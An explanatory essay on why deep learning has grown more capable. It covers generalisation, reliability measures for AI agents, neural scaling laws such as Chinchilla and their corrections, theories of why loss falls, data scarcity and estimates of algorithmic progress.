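# Why deep learning has become more powerful and more widely used, and what that means for its reliability

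## Neural networks, generalisation and the meaning of reliability

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains large neural networks on data. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's general form and supply examples, and a training procedure sets the weights, so engineers do not write the rules that the network follows. Since about 2012, deep learning has displaced older approaches to recognising images and speech, and it now underlies chatbots and software agents that act on a user's behalf.

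Nobody writes the rules a neural network follows, so people can't consult them to tell when it will fail. They have to judge the network by its record, which is usually an average, the share of test cases it got right. Whether that average justifies relying on the network depends on where the test cases came from, how its failures are distributed, and how serious a failure would be.

### How a network learns

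A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a *Nature* review that the first layer of an image classifier typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. These features emerge from training rather than being designed by engineers.

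Before training, the outputs are useless. The training program feeds in a labelled picture, say of a car, and the network returns a score for each possible category. A formula, the loss, condenses the gap between those scores and the right answer into one number. (For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word.) The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

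new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A single weight is enough to illustrate gradient descent. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. A typical system already had hundreds of millions of weights in 2015. Backpropagation finds all their gradients together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output layer. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a small batch of examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

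### What a test score promises

Gradient descent lowers the error on the training examples, but users need the network to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. The chapter *Generalization* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares two students preparing for an exam. One has memorised the answers to every past paper, so she scores 100% on recycled questions but may have no answer to new ones. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and may score about 90% on both. Deep networks can end up like either student, since they are large enough to fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly. Low training error is therefore weak evidence that a network will generalise.

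Developers therefore hold back some data. In the usual three-way split, described in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), they use training data to set the network's weights and validation data to guide choices such as its design or when to stop training. They leave the test data untouched until those choices are final. If a developer adjusts the model after seeing the test score, the test set has become part of development, and its score is no longer independent evidence of how the model will handle new cases. Developers have little else to rely on. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers found most training methods by trial and error, and theory plays a small part in everyday practice.

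The quantity that a test estimates has an exact definition. Let P be the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of cases from which the training data came. The generalisation error of a network f is

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], for cases (x, y) drawn from P

which is the average loss over an endless supply of fresh cases from P. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P exactly, but the average over an independent test set from the same P estimates it. With 1,000 test cases and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point. Small test sets are much weaker evidence, above all about rare cases. *Model validation in machine learning* has an example with 18 test cases of which only one is positive (one patient with the disease, say). Seventeen correct answers make 94.4% accuracy, and leave it almost entirely open whether the model can detect the disease.

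All of this assumes that future cases also come from P. Without that assumption, or another one about how new cases relate to old ones, we can't infer anything about future accuracy from the test score. The assumption covers how often each kind of case occurs, as well as which kinds occur. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of daytime photographs and 60% of night-time ones. If 5% of the test photographs are night-time, it scores about 97%. For a customer who takes half their photographs at night, its accuracy is 79.5%, even though the test included both kinds.

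Experimental results support the theory. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when researchers compared the same models on different image datasets, the ranking of the models largely held but their accuracy figures changed, even where the datasets were similar. A test score is therefore better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how accurate either will be at a particular job. Rankings are less reliable for language models, which train on so much of the internet that outsiders cannot tell how much of a test was in their training data. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) reported that the best systems of the time tended to perform worse when they moved from the laboratory to the field, where the cases differ from those in training (a distribution shift).

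### From image classifiers to agents

In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which asked programs to recognise a thousand classes of object in photographs. It had trained on more than a million labelled images, and it only classified photographs. Two later developments made it practical for one network to do many tasks. The transformer is a network design that proved easy to scale up, and next-token prediction is a training goal that needs no human labels, so developers could train on whatever text they could collect. The resulting models accept almost any task that a user can describe in words. Agents pursue a task over many steps, using tools and changing files, websites or business records. Deep learning has grown in power, meaning that its systems do harder things, and in scope, meaning that one system does more kinds of things. Growth in scope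 weakens the guarantee that a test set can give, because nobody can list the requests that a general assistant will receive, whereas a person could describe the cases an ImageNet classifier was for.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as average accuracy or success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs in use, and how bad its failures are. Engineers in other fields have long distinguished the two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the engineering definition to AI, under which a reliable system performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of those conditions, and evidence. A benchmark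 average alone specifies no period and often leaves out the conditions under which it should hold.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the aviation, nuclear power and car industries assess their systems, and from this identifies four aspects of reliability.

Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions end the same way. If an airline's AI agent approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two, it is inconsistent, whichever answer is right.

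Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change. For example, a tool may time out, a database may return its columns in a new order, or a customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1.

Predictability means that users can tell when the system is likely to fail. Its two parts are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 80% of questions and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users find the 20% it gets wrong.

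Bounded severity means that failures do limited harm. Rabanser and colleagues call this safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, and calculate the risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Pan and colleagues observe that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a modest number of test trials can easily miss the failures that make up most of the risk.

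Rabanser and colleagues grant that a system that is always right is also always consistent, but they reject the objection that reliability is therefore just capability, because agents remain well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Reliability also does not require great capability, since a modest system can be very reliable within known limits. A stronger objection is that the aspects of reliability are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is highly consistent but bad at its job, so the weight each aspect deserves depends on the application.

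### Random and systematic failure

Take two systems that are each right 90% of the time on the same set of tasks. The erratic system has a 10% chance of failing on any task, afresh at each attempt. The blind-spot system always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and always fails on the remaining tenth. A single run through a large set gives them much the same score. Three runs separate them:

| Outcome, averaged over tasks | Erratic system | Blind-spot system |
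|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 99.9% | 90% |
| All three attempts succeed | 72.9% | 90% |

Retries make the erratic system much more reliable because the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They don't help the blind-spot system, which fails every attempt on its bad tenth of cases. Retrying also requires some way to recognise a success, such as a program that checks the answer. Where no such check exists but answers can be compared, a majority vote over three attempts raises the erratic system's success rate to 97.2% and leaves the blind-spot system's at 90%.

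A system that fails only in a blind spot can be easier to manage than one that fails at random. Someone who finds the blind spot can send those cases to a person, and the system is right on everything else. An undiscovered blind spot is more troubling, because repeating the task gives the same wrong result without warning, and the same users may bear every failure.

Actual agents fail at some tasks consistently and at others intermittently. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for software work, reports the results of five attempts at each of 89 tasks using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent succeeded in 62.2% of attempts overall. It passed 39 tasks every time, failed 19 every time and had mixed results on 31. More than half of its failed attempts (95 of 168) were on the 19 tasks that it still had not solved after four retries. Some of those tasks may still be solvable,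 because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

Researchers have two measures for this. For one task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k succeed

If each of three independent attempts has a p = 70% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so pass@3, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 97.3%. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is 0.7³ = 34.3%. Programmers favour pass@k because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which the agent has to succeed every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3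 as a sign of reliability.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time, so an average success rate across tasks cannot be used as p, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formulas gives a pass@3 of 72.5% and a pass^3 of 4.3%. Calculating each task separately and then taking the weighted average gives 61.4% and 13.4%. Using the average success rate therefore overstates how often the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts and understates how often it succeeds in all three.

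The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large in practice. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and passed all 20 on 47.5% of the tasks. If every attempt had independently had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on only about 0.03% of the tasks. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could do dependably. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

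### How much failure a use can bear

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a person who reviews an assistant's output can catch errors before they have an effect. If the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, a 10% failure rate falls to 1%. This protection depends on how well the reviewer can spot errors, and for the assistant to be useful, reviewing its work must take less time than doing the work.

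When no one reviews an agent's work, the tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an agent tidies a company's database unattended. Each correct action saves one minute of work, and each wrong one takes 1,000 minutes to repair. The agent breaks even at a failure rate of about 0.1%. At 10%, it wastes roughly a hundred times as much time as it saves. The tolerable rate is lower still if a mistake cannot be undone, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a record.

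In *New Paper*, a companion post to the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes, unsupervised work once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. The number of actions matters too. At 10,000 actions a day, 99.9% accuracy leaves ten failures a day and 99.999% leaves one every ten days. A firm might accept a misfiled invoice every ten days, but a hospital could not accept a fatal drug dose that often.

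## Why more computing and data lower the error and leave rare cases for last

Getting from 90% accuracy to 99.9% means removing 99 of every 100 failures. The best-documented way to reduce a model's errors is to make it larger and train it on more data, both of which take more computing. Researchers can forecast the effect with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computing grows. The formula predicts only the average loss, so researchers can't use it to tell which failures will remain.

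### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

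The 2022 fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The same team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. An average loss of 1.94 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14% (the geometric mean).

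The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. A good predictor can be nearly certain of the word that follows "The capital of France is", but no predictor can be nearly certain of the word that follows "For her birthday she wanted a". Even an ideal predictor would therefore have a loss of E.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same amount of computing as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and about a quarter of the data. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.98, because its size term is lower than Chinchilla's, at 0.05, but its data term is higher, at 0.24. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

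A training budget is best split between weights and tokens when 1% more of either would lower the loss equally, that is, when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of tokens to weights stays almost constant as budgets grow if a and b are nearly equal. A hundred times the computing then allows ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, which became a rule of thumb. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheap to run.

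### Corrections to the 2022 fit

The published numbers turned out to be wrong, although the main recommendation survived. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. Their own estimate is

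L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 1.97 when added before rounding. The total has hardly changed, but the part that more size and data could remove has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16. The 2022 numbers gave a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted Chinchilla's design and the team's two other methods of estimation. The corrected numbers give about 20, which is consistent with both.

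Later work also supports growing size and data together. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the figure and found that the best model size grows as computing to the power of about 0.50, with more than forty times the uncertainty reported in the 2022 paper. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found an exponent of 0.51 and estimated the floor at 1.76. Estimates of the floor from the same set of experiments range from 1.69 to 1.82. That range is nearly as large as the removable loss in the corrected fit, so the formula gives a poor estimate of how much improvement is left.

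It also falls short of its reputation as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in computing grew. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a bias in another of the 2022 methods that appears even with noise-free data. When that method is applied to published data for Meta's Llama 3, the bias leads to choosing a model that is too small, which wastes about $1.4 million of computing.

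### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

Most AI companies keep their pretraining losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The figures are log-perplexities, meaning average next-token losses on data held out from training, and Pachocki connects them with what the models could do:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities at that level |
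|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model that Pachocki does not name | Began to resolve open problems in mathematics |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The series therefore gives users reason to expect, in general, that lower loss will bring new abilities, but they can't use it to predict whether the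 next model will be dependable at a particular job.

The essay acknowledges the metric's weaknesses. The held-out data are OpenAI's internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) describes as a fixed snapshot. Code is a poor test of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. The Chinchilla formula is based on different text, so OpenAI's figures can fall far below that formula's floor. Nobody knows the floor for the code. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and companies use different test data. It also does not reflect what happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which raises ability without lowering perplexity. For example, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives nearly equal losses for GPT-4o (0.904) and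 the much more capable o3 (0.902).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that the series barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. He reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. He doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI had little held-out data. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, during the series. Companies' results can be compared if they share both the test data and the tokenizer. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

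*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that lower perplexity does not always mean fewer wrong answers, even on a single test set. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so the answer it rates more likely is always right, but its average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth, so it gets a tenth of them wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.33. Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a model can lower its perplexity by being more confident in its right answers, even if it gets more answers wrong.

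### Learning skills in order of frequency

The size and data terms in the formula are power laws, so multiplying model size or the amount of data by a fixed factor always multiplies the corresponding term by another fixed factor. At a = 0.34, each doubling of model size cuts the size term by 21%. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern by supposing that prediction depends on a huge number of separate skills, such as recalling a certain fact or continuing a numbered list. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

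Models plausibly learn common skills first. Gradient descent averages over the training examples, so a skill that matters in one example out of ten affects the weights far more often than one that matters in one out of a million.

We can rank the skills from most to least often needed and assume that each case needs exactly one of them. Skill number k is needed in a fraction c/k^(a+1) of cases, where the constant c makes the fractions add up to 1. Lacking the needed skill adds a fixed amount h to the loss.

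1. A model that has learned the n commonest skills has extra loss only on cases that need skill n+1, n+2 and so on.
2. Its average extra loss is h × c × [1/(n+1)^(a+1) + 1/(n+2)^(a+1) + …].
3. When n is large, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve 1/x^(a+1) from n to infinity, which is 1/(a × n^a).
4. The extra loss is therefore about (h × c/a) × n^−a, a power law in the number of skills.

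To halve the extra loss, the model needs 2^(1/a) times as many skills. That is 4 times as many at a = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many at a = 0.1.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^−a, as in the scaling law. Adding data lowers the loss more slowly if a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill. Each further skill is rarer than the last, so finding enough examples of it takes more text, and the loss falls only as D^(−a/(a+1)). At a = 0.5, halving the extra loss takes 4 times the weights but 8 times the data.

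### What happens to the remaining errors

In this account, the average error falls smoothly while the remaining errors come from increasingly rare cases. If a = 0.5 and a model fails whenever it lacks a skill it needs, a model with the 100 most common skills fails on 7.6% of cases, and the most common skill it lacks is needed about once in 2,700 cases. A model with the 400 most common skills fails on 3.8% of cases, and the most common skill it lacks is needed about once in 21,000. Skills needed less than once in a million cases account for 14% of the first model's failures and 28% of the second's.

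This makes the better model harder to test. A test of 1,000 cases would show about 38 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate, but it would miss nearly all of the skills the model lacks. Even the most common of these has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the test. Retrying would not help when a skill is missing, and a user whose cases are mostly rare in the training data may benefit little from the lower average error.

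Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss on each token in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.4 billion weights. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which means that the model gave the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Some of those tokens would be hard for even a perfect model to predict.

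Even a common word can be a rare case if the text before it is unusual. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared two models with 1.4 billion weights and looked at the tokens on which the better one gained most. These were often "and", "of" or a closing bracket, and they were hard to predict because the text before them contained rare names, mixed scripts or broken pieces of words.

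### Evidence for and against the frequency account

Michaud and colleagues first tested their account on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. In each subtask, a network had to report whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce scaling laws in a problem built to suit it. Other researchers have since proved similar results for several simple models.

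The evidence is weaker for real language. As a rough way of finding a small Pythia model's skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped those that produced similar gradients. If the account is right, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which they count as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But a range of 0.2 either side of −1.24 allows values of a from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the extra loss would take more than 30 million times as many skills at the low end of that range and about 5 times as many at the high end.

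Most tokens also did not behave like the artificial subtasks. Their losses fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could be because predicting a token usually draws on many skills, or because there are no separate skills and learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption of separate skills is probably their riskiest. Their simplest model also implies that b equals a/(a+1). With a = 0.348 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, b would be about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

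Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence for the frequency account. They trained models repeatedly on small, fixed datasets and compared several formulas for predicting the loss. One derived from the frequency account had a typical error of 0.013, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula, which has one more adjustable number. Their own modified version reduced the error to 0.008. The Chinchilla formula did badly because it treats model size and data separately, whereas in these experiments extra data helped large models more than small ones. A good fit doesn't establish that the frequency account is right, though, because a different theory published in 2026 leads to the same scaling behaviour.

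### Rival explanations

An older theory, by Sharma and Kaplan, assumes that the possible inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions and that a network approximates the right answer patch by patch. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many of them, so error falls as a power law in model size, and falls more slowly when d is large. In the simplest version, a larger model improves the approximation everywhere at once, rather than adding rare skills that smaller models lack.

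*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) attributes the fall in loss to reduced interference between features in wider networks. A layer of width m has room for only m perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. These overlaps cause interference. If the directions are spread evenly, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the resulting loss. When there is little superposition, loss in the paper's small model depends on how often the unlearned features occur, much as in the frequency account. When there is a lot, the network represents nearly all the features imperfectly, and missing features account for almost none of the loss.

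Liu and colleagues found that, across publicly available language models, loss fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such a match does not show why loss falls, and proposes testing whether measured interference predicts how loss changes with width.

Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 randomly connected points. They checked that the data contained no power laws, and the loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data. Ordinary statistics may explain part of this, because when a table of probabilities is estimated by counting, the average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, whatever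 the table contains. The experiment is good evidence against treating every scaling law as a sign of skills ranked by frequency, but frequency may still matter in language, where word frequencies do follow a power law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived scaling laws from such word frequencies and a limit on model width, and their predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

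*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from measurements of the text itself. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−c). With D tokens of training data, random noise in the measured link is about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)). If the removable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−g) when the model uses n earlier tokens, the extra loss falls as D^(−g/(2c)). This prediction, which has no adjustable parameters, matched the losses of models trained on Wikipedia articles and on simple stories. On this account, a model learns to use distant context last, so its remaining errors would be concentrated in cases that depend on something far back in a document.

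These explanations can all be partly true, since a model may lack rare skills, learn common ones imprecisely and fail to use distant context all at once. But they have different consequences for reliability, and we can't tell from a smooth scaling curve which of them apply. Loss is concentrated in a minority of tokens, which is direct evidence that errors are uneven. The stronger claim, that rarity determines which errors remain, is still a hypothesis and is well supported only for problems designed around it.

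### Whether human-written text is running out

Scaling data in proportion to model size requires a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion weights should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights on about 216 trillion. Even the Chinchilla run used its Wikipedia text 3.4 times. Xu and colleagues expect a shortage because computing is growing faster than the supply of natural text. They cite a 2024 estimate that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the best amount of data would slightly more than double each year.

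Developers can train on the same text repeatedly. The first few repetitions help nearly as much as new text, but the benefit fades, and a model that sees the same passages too often starts to memorise them. Xu and colleagues studied how to delay this, using at most 400 million distinct tokens. A strong penalty on large weights cut the loss of a mid-sized model from 3.88 to 3.42. Hiding random words in the input during part of the training helped further, by about as much as 30% more text would. Even so, their fitted formula implies that halving the removable loss would take 256 times as much distinct text, even for a model of unlimited size. Their experiments were much smaller than commercial training runs, so that figure may not hold for leading models.

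The shortage of fresh human text had not stopped progress by late 2026. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell fastest that year, which Pachocki attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. The shortage limits one way of lowering the loss, but developers have others.

If the frequency account is right, however, a shortage of text would affect rare skills most. Suppose a model needs 100 different examples to learn a skill that appears once in every ten billion tokens. It then needs a trillion tokens of distinct text. If only half a trillion exist, they contain about 50 examples. Training on the same text again would only repeat those examples, so someone would have to find or write the rest.

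## How much better methods, better data and cheaper computing have contributed

A developer who runs short of new text can still improve a model by training it more efficiently or choosing its data better. Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all gains that extra computing does not explain, but they disagree about how much comes from methods and how much from data. The difference matters to users because it affects which failures go away. A more efficient training method has an effect like that of extra computing and may help with every kind of case, whereas data chosen to raise test scores may help mainly with cases that resemble the tests.

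### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of computing an old method needs to reach a given result divided by the amount the new one needs. If the old method needs 100 units of computing to score 60% on a test and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. A developer who switches to the new method and still uses 100 units gets the result that the old method would have needed 400 units to reach.

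If reaching 80% takes 10,000 units of computing with the old method and 1,000 with the new one, the gain at that level is 10, but it can differ at other levels. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of the computing budget instead of a single number. In a study of image classifiers, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that estimates of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

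### Dividing the credit

Companies rarely publish the experiments that would measure such gains directly, so researchers compare models that are already out. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from MIT, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a regression to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions:

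log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training computing) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, after a correction for guessing. Ten times the computing adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect is the gain developers in general made over time at the same level of computing. Between the first period and the last it was 0.69, equivalent to multiplying computing by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

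When several causes act together, their contributions are hard to separate. Shapley decomposition is a rule for dividing the credit among them. Suppose a model scores 40 points. More computing alone would raise the score to 60, better methods alone to 50, and both together to 80. If we add computing first, computing adds 20 points and methods add 20. If we add methods first, methods add 10 and computing adds 30. The Shapley rule averages over the two orders, which gives computing 25 points and methods 15.

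Mertens and colleagues used the rule to divide up the variation in scores across all 809 models. Computing explained 32% of it, lasting differences between companies explained 14%, and progress shared by the whole field explained less than 10%. Nearly half was specific to individual models. Epoch AI had earlier attributed about 45% of progress in image classifiers to computing, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

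Computing has a much larger role among the best models. The top model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the top model of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The 5,000-fold increase in computing accounts for 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and company differences for 0.3. The remainder is about −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did less well for the computing it used than OpenAI's other models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computing explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Methods matter more for small models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold.

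The split depends on which models are included. When the regression covers only the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient on computing drops to 0.47 and the period effect rises to 0.80. The same formula then puts shared progress at about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. The budget for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate, although the main result held when the team dropped all models with such estimates. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and led most benchmarks by the end of the period.

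### Estimates of the yearly gain

A 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024 is roughly threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 230 models dating back to 2012. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale of capability and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with one thirty-sixth of the computing.

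All these numbers are uncertain. Anson Ho collected them in a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where the sixfold estimate ranges from 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates of 10 and 20. Companies often keep their training budgets secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend line has few points. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies were equally efficient at any given time, and a critic showed that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, including gains made after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

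Ho is also suspicious of the high estimates. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would compound to a million-fold gain between them, yet the two networks are not very different in design.

### Crossing old recipes with new data

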